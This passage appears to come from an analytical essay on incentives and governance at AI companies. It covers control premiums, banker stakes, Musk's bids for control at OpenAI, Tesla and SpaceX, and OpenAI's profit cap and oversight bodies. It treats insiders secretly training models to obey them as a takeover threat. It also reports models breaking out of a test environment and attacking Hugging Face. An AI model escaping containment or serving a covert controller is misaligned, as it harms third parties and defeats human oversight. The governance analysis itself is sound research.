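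Premiums were lower in countries that had laws protecting small shareholders and enforced those laws. They were also lower where more people read newspapers, companies paid the taxes they owed, and firms faced more competition. When Dyck and Zingales tested these explanations against each other, the press and tax enforcement mattered most. They argued that tax enforcement helps because tax inspectors and small shareholders both want to know what the company really earned. An inspector who stops an owner from selling the company's oil cheaply to his own offshore firm also protects the other shareholders. The sample had only 39 countries, and good courts, newspapers and tax offices tend to occur together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, found that premiums fell over time and that investor protection still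 mattered in sales between 1999 and 2007.

Some companies, including some AI companies, have two classes of shares, one of which carries extra votes, and economists can also compare the prices of the two. The people who ordinarily trade these shares will never run the company, so the premium they pay for the extra votes depends on how likely they think a fight for control is and what someone would then offer for those votes. In the United States, this premium is usually very small but rises sharply when rivals are fighting for control. A low premium today is therefore weak evidence that control will be worth little later.

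Both methods measure what control is worth in money to a potential buyer. Dyck and Zingales accept that some owners enjoy being in charge, but they find it "hard to justify multimillion dollars premia with the pure pleasure of command". That is reasonable for the deals they studied, but their sample contains only owners who agreed to sell. It leaves out founders who value control more than any buyer does, because they turn down every offer.

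It also leaves out anything the seller values about control but cannot transfer to a buyer. A founder might want to run the company because he started it, or because he trusts only his own judgement about a dangerous technology. A buyer would pay nothing for these benefits because he would not receive them. If such a founder did sell, he would want compensation for losing them, but he could get only as much as control was worth to the buyer.

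### Bankers with fortunes at stake

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many bank executives held large stakes in their own banks, which are supposed to make executives careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 95 American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held $35.6 million in his bank's shares and options, about eight times his annual pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held $1.06 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $911.5 million.

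These holdings did not protect the banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz calculated how many dollars each chief executive would gain if his bank's share price rose by 1%, and compared this with the bank's returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chiefs had more to gain or lose did worse, with returns 9.6 percentage points lower for each increase of one standard deviation. The result held when they left out the investment banks. They found no clear relationship between returns and the percentage of the bank that the chief owned. Large cash bonuses and stock options, which many people blamed for the crisis, did not predict worse returns after Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for other differences between the banks.

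More than three-quarters of the bank chief executives reported no sales of shares in 2007 and 2008, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any of the chief executives had hedged. The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, although the median loss was $5.1 million. The article's explanation is that those with large stakes took risks they wrongly believed would be good for shareholders.

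*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) examined the same crisis, comparing what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman had received from cash bonuses and share sales since 2000 with what they had owned at the start of that period.

| In January 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns' top five | Lehman's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
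| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Holdings left after the collapse | $29 million | nothing |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Fuld's shares lost $931 million from their peak, but he still ended up about $222 million ahead. Cayne, who had kept most of his shares, ended up only about $28 million ahead. People who held shares in either bank throughout lost most of their money. The executives did not have to return any bonuses, because their pay arrangements predated the clawback rules written after 2008 and did not require it.

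The two studies are compatible, since an executive can lose a fortune in 2008 and still be richer than he was in 2000, but they point to different lessons. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that chiefs with more at stake did not run safer banks, which suggests that giving them still more shares would not have helped. Bebchuk and colleagues found that executives could profit from short-term results that later reversed, so the lesson is to keep pay at risk for longer. An executive who sells some shares every year has a reason to accept a higher chance of disaster at some unknown date, even if he does not expect one. Bebchuk and colleagues do not claim that this reason drove anyone's decisions, and two banks would be too few to show it.

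Both banks already made executives wait five years before selling most of the shares they were awarded. That restrains an executive in his second year, but after ten years he has a batch of shares unlocking every year and can sell old shares as fast as he receives new ones. The Lehman team sold 23.5 million shares between 2000 and 2007, more than the 18.8 million they held in 2008. Vesting at an AI company has the same weakness once people have stayed long enough, although rapid growth in the value of their unsold shares may hide it for a while.

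The bankers also show that a stake deters people only from acts they think might lose them the stake. If Fuld had put the chance of a collapse at 1% and valued every dollar equally, the risk to his $911.5 million would have mattered to him about as much as a certain loss of $9 million. He made $109 million from selling shares in 2006 alone. A founder who is very sure of himself poses the same problem for an AI company. The condition for deterrence depends on how likely he thinks he is to succeed, and if he overestimates his chances, he underestimates the threat of forfeiture.

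The financial crisis does not show that equity cannot deter misconduct. It provides almost no evidence about people who plot against their own company, because the bankers were not trying to take anything from their shareholders, who would have profited if the bets had paid off. The bankers' own shares gave them a reason to take risks as well as a reason to fear them. They were in a similar position to the researcher who stands to gain if her company escapes its overseers.

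### How far this applies to AGI

The premiums paid for controlling blocks provide a baseline for the value of control if AGI made no difference. At the American average of 3.5%, control of Anthropic would be worth $42 billion beyond the value of the shares, based on the company's July 2026 value of $1.2 trillion. If people value every dollar equally and anyone who fails to seize control is certain to lose their stake, a stake of about $4.7 billion would deter someone with a 10% chance of success. Each Anthropic co-founder holds more than four times that amount. The researcher's $90 million would deter her only if her chance of success were below about one in 470.

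At the Brazilian average of 65%, control of the same company would be worth $780 billion, and the stake needed to deter a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success would be about $87 billion, more than four times what a co-founder has. If the pattern across countries reflects cause and effect, much of the difference in the value of control comes from how easily courts, reporters and tax inspectors can stop an owner from using it for personal gain. An AI company, or the government overseeing it, might then make a takeover less tempting by limiting what anyone in control can do, as well as by making a takeover harder or raising the penalty. For example, an outside body might have to approve any change to whose instructions the model follows.

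This would help only if the limits survived the takeover. Someone who controls an ordinary company still has to obey the law, which is partly why such control is worth so little in the United States. A person who controlled AGI might be above the law. Control would then be worth more than the highest premium in the data, and no sale of a controlling block could show how much more. The limits also work less well against a founder who wants to be in charge for its own sake, although he might lose interest if he no longer had the final say.

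The studies of founders are even harder to extrapolate to AGI. Wasserman's median company had raised $7 million, and a founder who kept control of it ran a firm of 26 people. Someone who would give up a seventh of a small company's value to keep running it might give up far more to decide how AGI is used, or might find that prospect frightening and prefer the money. Leading AI companies also need enormous amounts of capital, which might force their founders to give up control. Wasserman expected a stronger trade-off in industries that need a lot of capital, but the difference from other industries was not statistically significant.

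Some AI founders may not have had to choose between money and control. When investors are desperate to buy shares, they may accept terms that leave the founder in charge, so he gets both. His wealth then doesn't show how much of it he would give up to stay in charge. That would become clear only if someone could refuse him one or the other.

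## Musk's three negotiations over control: OpenAI, Tesla and SpaceX

Elon Musk has negotiated for control of a company building AI three times. In 2017 his OpenAI cofounders rejected his terms, and he left a few months later. In 2025 shareholders of the carmaker Tesla agreed to give him more shares, and so more votes, if he made the company several times more valuable. In 2026 the rocket company SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI, let him vote 1.3 billion shares that he may never be able to sell. Money should also influence Musk less than any other insider. SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 took his wealth past $1 trillion on paper, according to *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’* (Occhino, 2026).

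### OpenAI, 2017 to 2018

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk as its biggest donor. By 2017 its founders knew it would need much more money, and they discussed creating a for-profit subsidiary to raise it. They considered giving Musk a majority interest and almost complete control over its operations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk also wanted to control the board at first and to be chief executive, a job Sam Altman wanted too.

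Musk had an ordinary commercial argument for a large share. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he gave OpenAI about $38 million and thought his equity should reflect his position as its largest backer. He had originally promised $1 billion.

Two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected in a September 2017 email that later became public through litigation. They told Musk that his terms would give him a path to absolute control over AGI. He had told them he did not want such control, but they thought his conduct in the negotiation showed how much it mattered to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he disliked the role. They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship, which he feared Google's AI laboratory DeepMind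 might create. Altman gave the same reason in court in 2026, saying that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions.

Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt later told a jury that Musk had cut off his quarterly donations of $5 million in the middle of the talks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Savitt also accused him of trying to merge OpenAI with Tesla. The other founders still refused to give him control, and Musk left the board in February 2018. They may have been confident of finding other investors, but they were giving up their largest source of money at the time.

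At least one of them, Brockman, was also thinking about his own finances. In a 2017 journal entry, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) dates the entry to only days after he had told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The news site TokenFeed describes another entry, in which Brockman worried that a promise to stay a nonprofit would turn out to be a lie if the founders set up a for-profit company a few months later. Brockman later testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

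If Musk had taken most of the equity, Brockman would probably have received less, so Brockman's objection to Musk's terms also suited him financially. The objection could still have been sincere, since he could want a billion dollars and also not want somebody else to control AGI.

Musk eventually sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying the charity he had funded. He sought the removal of both men and as much as $134 billion, which would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm. At the trial in April and May 2026, OpenAI's lawyers tried to show that Musk was hungry for power, while his lawyers tried to show that Altman and Brockman wanted personal profit (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026).

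The court decided neither question. After two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The competing accounts of 2017 therefore still come from people with a great deal at stake. The case also shows a weakness in legal duties as a constraint on insiders. Musk's lawyer had asked Brockman why he had not given most of his gains to the nonprofit, and a victory for Musk might have led to one of the largest forfeitures ever, but the missed deadline ruled that out whether or not anyone had done wrong.

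### Tesla, 2025

Musk wants Tesla to lead in robots and self-driving vehicles. In January 2024 he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable with this plan unless he had about 25% of Tesla's votes, and that otherwise he would prefer to build such products elsewhere. He added that he would accept a second class of shares with extra votes, but understood that a listed Delaware company could not create one. Because every Tesla share has one vote, he could get more votes only by getting more shares.

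In September 2025 Tesla's board offered Musk up to 12% of the company's stock over ten years. Profit, a Pakistani business magazine, puts the award at about $1 trillion, or $878 billion after subtracting what the shares were worth when the board approved the plan. To earn all of it, he would have to raise Tesla's market value from about $1.5 trillion to $8.5 trillion and meet operating targets such as putting a million robotaxis on the road and selling a million humanoid robots. His share of the votes would then rise from roughly 15% to about 29%.

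On a call with investors that October, Musk asked whether shareholders could oust him after he built an enormous "robot army". He wanted enough votes to strongly influence it, but not so many that nobody could fire him if he went insane. According to *Profit*, he was more interested in the votes than in the money.

He also threatened to leave if he did not get the award, which Electrek (2025) described as probably a bluff. Tesla's board at least argued as if it took the threat seriously. According to Fortune (2025), the board maintained that the stake Musk wanted was essential to keep him "focused" and committed for at least another seven and a half years. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders that the company could lose significant value without him. The company apparently feared his departure, whereas vesting usually makes the employee fear leaving.

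Several large investors opposed the plan. Norway's sovereign wealth fund objected to its size, to the dilution of other shareholders and to Tesla's dependence on one person. The Verge Today lists the American Federation of Teachers and several New York City pension funds among the other opponents. Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services, which advise investors on how to vote, recommended against it.

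The plan passed on 6 November 2025 with 77% of the votes, according to PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award*. World Auto Forum's *Elon Musk’s $1 trillion Tesla pay plan wins shareholder approval* explains that Musk could vote his own shares because Tesla had moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas. But *Tesla’s Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid* (2025) cites an analysis in which the award would have passed even without insiders' shares.

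Tesla could still constrain Musk somewhat after the vote. He had to reach the targets before he received the shares or their voting rights, and because he had only about 15% of the votes, he could lose a fight over his job. A year later he had met none of the targets, according to *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026).

### SpaceX, 2026

SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in February 2026. A month earlier, SpaceX's board had granted Musk one billion restricted shares, which he holds but cannot sell until he meets certain conditions. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides them into 15 nearly equal batches. The first batch requires SpaceX to reach a market value of $500 billion, and the last requires $7.5 trillion. Every batch also requires a permanent colony of at least a million people on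 Mars.

At the listing price of $135 a share, SpaceX was worth about $1.75 trillion, already more than the first three market-value targets. The colony is therefore the harder condition, and estimates of when it could exist range from several decades away to never (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk's proposed pay package in SpaceX's IPO filing*).

In March the board replaced an award that Musk had received from xAI with another 302 million restricted shares. These vest only if the company reaches market values from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion and has data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The same filing cites a forecast that all the world's data centres will need 235 gigawatts in 2030, less than a four-hundredth as much.

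Musk can already vote all of these shares, but SpaceX is withholding their financial value until he builds a city on another planet. Each carries ten votes, compared with one for each share SpaceX sold to the public, so the unvested shares account for about a fifth of all the votes in the company.

The awards have almost no power to restrain someone who mainly wants control. Musk would lose his restricted shares only if his employment ended before he met the targets, and under SpaceX's charter, only the holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. He holds about 94% of those shares, counting options he can already exercise. In the condition for deterrence, the stake he could forfeit, L, may be enormous, but the chance that the company takes it without his consent, d, is close to zero.

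Musk would keep control even without the restricted shares. By the filing's method of counting, he had 84.4% of the votes after the listing, or about 81% without the unvested shares. If a court cancelled both awards, he would lose a potential fortune but could still choose the board.

Musk could also sell most of his SpaceX shares and keep control of the company. As long as any ten-vote shares exist, they elect 51% of the directors, a rule that an association of institutional investors objected to before the listing (CII, 2026). Other people hold about 384 million of these shares. If they kept them, Musk would need only slightly more than that to keep choosing most of the board and to remain impossible to dismiss. That would be about 3% of SpaceX's shares, worth roughly $52 billion at the listing price. Other shareholders would then bear nearly all the cost of his mistakes.

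Shareholders who object will struggle to sue him. Texas rules protect directors and officers from liability except in cases such as fraud or a knowing violation of the law (Ervine, 2026, *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*). SpaceX has also used a Texas rule to bar people with less than 3% of the shares, which would be about $53 billion of stock at the listing price, from suing on the company's behalf. SpaceX also bars class actions and sends disputes that the Texas Business Court does not hear to arbitration.

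The awards may still influence what Musk does with his control. They give him a reason to make SpaceX more valuable and to build computing capacity on a scale nobody has attempted. But they reward him for moving faster. He has also wanted to colonise Mars since childhood, so the board may be paying him for something he would have done anyway.

### Was control what he wanted?

Musk's demands suggest that he values control above money. Kirkham (2026), in *Musk's pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*, says Musk's "ultimate goal" is control over his corporate empire. But at least two other explanations each fit some of the evidence.

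One possible explanation is that Musk wanted votes to protect his wealth. Someone with hundreds of billions of dollars in a company has good reason to worry about who runs it, particularly if he thinks nobody else could run it as well. This would explain much of what Musk wanted at Tesla, where he had a large fortune but too few votes to stop others from removing him. It is less convincing at OpenAI, where he had made donations and held no shares, although he may have expected a majority stake to become valuable.

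Musk already had an overwhelming majority of the votes at SpaceX, so protecting his wealth cannot explain why he needed another 13 billion, and the wish for control does not explain it very well either. He might have wanted insurance against future share issues that would dilute his votes, such as one to buy another large company. He may also have wanted the restricted shares for the money, with the votes as an extra.

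The other explanation is that talking about control is a good way to bargain for money. Asking for enough votes to keep a robot army in safe hands sounds more responsible than asking for a trillion dollars. At Tesla, both requests led to the same award because the votes came with the shares. Musk had earlier been willing to accept extra votes without extra shares, but this is only weak evidence against this explanation because he thought Tesla couldn't create such votes.

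The exchange of Musk's xAI award is better evidence, because he gained votes while putting money at risk. He had already met the old award's first target and received 25 million ordinary SpaceX shares, worth about $3.4 billion at the listing price. He exchanged these and the rest of the award for almost exactly the number of shares that the old award would have given him in full. The new shares had ten votes each, and he could vote them all immediately, but the data centres in space became a new condition for keeping them. He therefore accepted a real chance of losing $3.4 billion in return for 120 times as many votes as the 25 million shares had carried.

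Tax might be part of the reason, and $3.4 billion was only about half a percent of Musk's roughly $700 billion stake in SpaceX. That is like the researcher with $90 million of shares giving up about $440,000. Musk's choice suggests that he cared about votes, but it doesn't show how much more he would have paid for them. He also might not lose the money. Pay experts told Reuters that SpaceX's board could revise his targets after a merger, and he chooses most of that board.

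His refusal to stay at OpenAI without control may have cost him much more. Judging by Brockman's stake, a minority stake negotiated in 2017 could now be worth tens of billions of dollars. But in 2018 it could just as easily have ended up worthless, so what he gave up by leaving was worth far less at the time.

The possible merger of Tesla and SpaceX may provide a clearer test. Barclays analysts estimated, according to Mullick, that if SpaceX bought Tesla at the two companies' early November 2026 valuations, Musk would own about 37% of the combined company and have 56% of its votes. This would give him a majority at Tesla without meeting any of his targets, when meeting all of them would have brought him only 29%. His share of SpaceX's votes would fall, but he would keep a majority.

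A merger would not automatically give Musk the full Tesla award. Under the plan, it could excuse him from some of the operating targets, but Tesla would have to be worth at least $2 trillion before he received any stock. At exactly that value, he would receive $20 billion of shares before deductions, a fiftieth of the award's headline value of $1 trillion. If he accepted such a deal without a replacement for the rest of the award, he would be giving up a chance at an enormous sum in exchange for control of Tesla. If the combined company gave him an equally generous new award, the merger would be much weaker evidence that he values control over money.

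Musk still needs other people's agreement to merge SpaceX and Tesla. The News International's *SpaceX and Tesla advance talks on record $3.5 trillion merger* (2026) reports that five directors from the two companies are negotiating without him. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* reports that the terms were still unsettled on 4 December and that any deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares.

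Musk is a poor guide to how much other insiders value control. With logarithmic utility, someone who already has $1 trillion would gain only about a quarter as much satisfaction from another $878 billion as a researcher would from going from $10 million to $100 million. If Musk is indifferent to money, that could be because he has so much of it. Brockman and Sutskever, who were far less rich in 2017, left no comparable record of seeking control for themselves. Founders who took the money and gave up control without a public fight would also attract much less attention, so the best-documented case is likely to be an extreme one.

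Musk's record also doesn't show whether he would break rules to gain control. He asked for it openly, and at Tesla most of the other shareholders' votes went in his favour. Someone who has never asked for votes might be more willing to secretly train a model to obey him than someone who demands them in a negotiation.

Other founders can copy his contract, though, whatever their motives. Investors paid $75 billion for SpaceX shares in the listing, on terms that prevent Musk from being dismissed without his consent. A founder who only wanted to protect his fortune could ask for the same terms. If he later came to want control for its own sake, his shareholders couldn't use his pay to restrain him.

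## OpenAI's profit cap and the duties that replaced it

SpaceX gave Musk control that does not depend on his fortune. OpenAI took a different approach in the years after he left it. It capped what investors and staff could earn from AGI and left control with a nonprofit board, most of whose members could hold no stake in the company.

The nonprofit needed investors because donors had given too little. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, says in the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that by 2019 it had raised $130 million of the $1 billion it hoped for. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a company that could offer investors a return.

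### How the cap worked

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees became limited partners, with a claim on the company's profits but no right to run it. A profit cap limited how much each holder could receive, and any profit beyond the caps went to the nonprofit. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in. TechCrunch explained at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. Employees received similarly capped units, which OpenAI called "startup-like equity".

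OpenAI also tried to stop people from voting on their own payouts. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company at one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where the interests of people with a stake might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee agreed in writing that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of its principles, came first, even if that cost them some or all of their money.

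OpenAI expected to set lower caps on new investors' returns as it grew. It negotiated each cap separately, and in 2021 Altman said the multiple was in "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collected the public evidence. Microsoft's terms were consistent with this, since a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times, as GeekWire reported from the 2026 trial.

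Together, all the holders' caps came to far more. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion before everyone had received their target (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The nonprofit would receive about $6 billion of that, or 2.2%, and then everything above the $275 billion.

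### What a ceiling does to incentives

Suppose the investor who put in $10 million now has a claim worth $800 million. The company could release a risky product that is equally likely to double its value or halve it. Without a cap, he would get $1.6 billion or $400 million, an average of $1 billion, so he favours the release. With a cap of $1 billion, the average falls to $700 million, less than his current claim, so he would rather wait.

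If his claim were worth only $100 million, he would favour the release with or without the cap, because both possible outcomes, $200 million and $50 million, are far below it. A cap therefore makes people more cautious only when they are close to it. In 2019 OpenAI's first investors were very far from their cap of a hundredfold return. Later investors were capped at single-digit multiples, so they were closer to the limit.

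A cap also limits how much people can lose. If the researcher's shares rose a hundredfold to $9 billion, they would deter her from attempting a takeover unless her chance of success was above about 59%, assuming logarithmic utility and control worth $1 trillion. If her shares were capped at $90 million, the threshold would stay at 20%.

Once an insider's returns reach the cap, she gains nothing from further profit, but control over what the company's AI does is as valuable to her as before. The cap therefore gives her less reason to help the company rush out a product, but also less reason to refuse if a colleague suggests secretly training the model to obey the two of them.

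The cap also gives every holder a reason to get rid of it. An investor who has reached his maximum return can earn more only by renegotiating his contract, which could be worth a great deal to him. Only the nonprofit was certain to lose from removing the caps, because it would give up its share of the profits above them. Chan Loui noted in 2024 that the nonprofit had reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, while investors valued the business at $157 billion, and that all the nonprofit's staff had moved to the company. Volunteer, part-time directors would have had to defend the cap.

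### How the cap came off

The profit caps began to rise before OpenAI removed them. Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft's cap grew by 20% a year from 2025, on top of an inflation adjustment, until OpenAI had paid it in full. At 20% a year, a $92 billion cap roughly doubles in four years and reaches about $570 billion in ten. Few companies grow that fast for long, so a long-term investor might never have reached the cap.

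Newer investors wanted ordinary shares. According to Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, OpenAI made a commitment in autumn 2024 to investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank, and later argued that exchanging their profit-sharing units for ordinary shares would satisfy that commitment. That December, OpenAI also proposed to end the nonprofit's control, leaving it as a minority shareholder that ran charitable programmes. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected to parts of the plan. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove the profit caps but keep the nonprofit in control. It completed the change on 28 October 2025.

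Altman explained the decision in a letter to staff (OpenAI 2025), writing that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but that there were now many great AGI companies. This is not a very good reason, because if competition keeps profits down, the caps will rarely limit what anyone is paid, and investors lose little by accepting them. The caps cost investors a lot only if one company becomes enormously profitable, which is the case OpenAI adopted them for.

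Altman's argument about money is stronger. He wrote that serving everyone who wanted OpenAI's products would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. Investors will pay for even a small chance of an enormous return, and a cap takes that chance away. He also told reporters that a more ordinary structure would make it easier to buy other companies (Fortune, 2025). The old structure was complicated. *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (Levine, 2025) describes employees, venture capitalists and Microsoft as all having claims on different parts of OpenAI's future profits. Chan Loui, who had many criticisms of the original plan, accepted that donations alone would not have kept OpenAI in the race.

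Critics thought the change would make OpenAI less careful. Advisor Perspectives (2025) argued that pressure from investors would now push it to release systems faster and with less attention to safety. That follows from the arithmetic of the risky product, at least for holders who were near their caps. The practical effect is less clear, because OpenAI was already racing against companies that had never limited their investors' profits.

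Other critics objected to the price. thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* compared the deal to a mugging in which the mugger demands all your money and settles for half. The nonprofit gave up everything above the caps in return for 26% of the company, and it does not have to wait for other holders to reach their targets. Whether it lost money depends on how much the company eventually pays out. The table assumes that the $275 billion of caps would have grown by 20% a year for ten years, to about $1.7 trillion, before OpenAI paid anyone.

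| Total paid to all holders | Nonprofit's share under the 2023 caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | about $22 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | about $1.3 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | about $8.3 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

These figures are rough. They leave out the caps of investors who joined after 2023, which would have reduced the nonprofit's share under the old terms, and any new shares that would dilute its 26% stake. They also leave out a warrant that gives the nonprofit extra shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant would provide, but they might close some of the gap in the bottom row.

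The nonprofit is probably better off than it was under the profit cap if OpenAI becomes only one of the world's biggest companies, but much worse off if OpenAI comes to own a large part of the economy. The second possibility was the main reason to have a cap. If owners of AI capital end up with nearly everything, as Trammell and Patel expect, the old terms would have sent most of OpenAI's share to the nonprofit.

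### What OpenAI has instead

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit is the OpenAI Foundation. When the restructuring took effect, the foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former staff and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All shareholders own the same kind of stock, with no cap on returns. By the spring of 2026, the foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion.

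The foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, not from its 26% stake. While the foundation holds those shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, other shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other votes would have to favour it.

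The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, worked together and set further conditions before agreeing not to object. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". OpenAI agreed to a list of terms with each attorney general. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract that neither side can end alone, and a court in San Francisco hears any dispute about it.

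Under the most unusual condition, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, which directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance against its public purpose.

The foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must give the committee an effective right of approval over its actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors regularly get.

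Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information, all without resistance from the company. But Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explains that the committee does not ordinarily decide whether to release a model. A staff group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to stop a release.

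It can do so only if it knows about the problem. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the company took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs. It also found no public evidence that the committee, which consists of part-time directors, has its own staff. An insider secretly training a model to obey him would take more care to hide it than those agents did.

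Not For Private Gain also argues that the foundation's warrant could bias it towards speed, because it pays out only if the shares rise tenfold within 15 years. The same objection applies to the old structure, perhaps more strongly, because the nonprofit owned every dollar above the caps. The deadline is new, however, and it rewards earlier profits over later ones. Under both structures the money goes to a charity, so its directors do not personally get richer.

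### What directors' duties can do

Most of these conditions rely on directors to do their duty. The foundation's directors owe loyalty and care to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. Courts will usually defer to them, as they do to other directors, when they decide carefully and have no conflict of interest, even if a model they approved turns out to be dangerous.

The mission-only rule makes that deference less of an obstacle to critics. The law lets a director of an ordinary public benefit corporation give profit a lot of weight in a safety decision. At OpenAI, giving profit any weight in that decision breaks the rule, so a critic does not have to show that the director got the balance wrong.

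She does have to show what the director was thinking, which is difficult because a director who wants to release a model for the money can justify the release by citing the mission. Altman's May 2025 letter described giving people AI tools as one of the most direct ways to fulfil the mission, and he may well be right. A director who shares his view would approve most releases without considering profit. OpenAI has also not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", although everything the committee does in that role is covered. Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to demand written records made at the time of each important decision, which would help a court more than a director's later account.

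Overlapping boards make loyalty harder still. All but two of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so if they used the foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI argues that the overlap avoids fragmented governance. A separate board would have less reason to protect the business, though it would also know less about it.

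Only shareholders can sue OpenAI's directors for failing to balance the company's purposes, and Delaware law sets a minimum holding for those who sue. While the company is private, they must own at least 2% of it between them, which would be $17 billion of stock at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in the spring of 2026. Once it is listed, $2 million is enough. Microsoft or the foundation could sue today, but the researcher with $90 million of shares could not sue without help from much richer holders. Large investors seldom have a reason to object when directors favor profit over the company's other purposes.

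The attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public, but their power is over the nonprofit. They could act if the foundation's directors kept a company director who was undermining the mission, or if the safety committee let a dangerous release through for commercial reasons. They can also enforce the terms OpenAI agreed with them. They have better access to the company than an ordinary plaintiff, since its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter. But their offices have many other charities to supervise and no particular expertise in training AI.

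Legal enforcement is slow. Musk's lawsuit reached a jury about nine years after the founders had argued over control. That delay might be tolerable if someone took too much money, because a court can order them to return it. A court can also cancel a merger or remove a director, but its orders work only on people who still have to obey them. If an insider gains lasting control of an AGI, a judgment against him two years later may have no effect, and the threat of one will not deter him from trying.

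The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. This would expose an attempt to take over by merging the company or rewriting its charter, and give the state time to ask a judge to block it. Someone who altered a model's training would not have to notify anyone. Legal duties can therefore protect the public better against a takeover through mergers or charter changes than against one through technical access.

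### A chief executive without shares

These rules are meant to keep stock from influencing safety decisions, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, holds none. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that he had no equity because he wanted to be "non-conflicted". At the same event he said that OpenAI would not go public soon, because it would probably make decisions about superintelligence that stock-market investors would find very strange. On his account, neither shares of his own nor public shareholders would push him towards profit.

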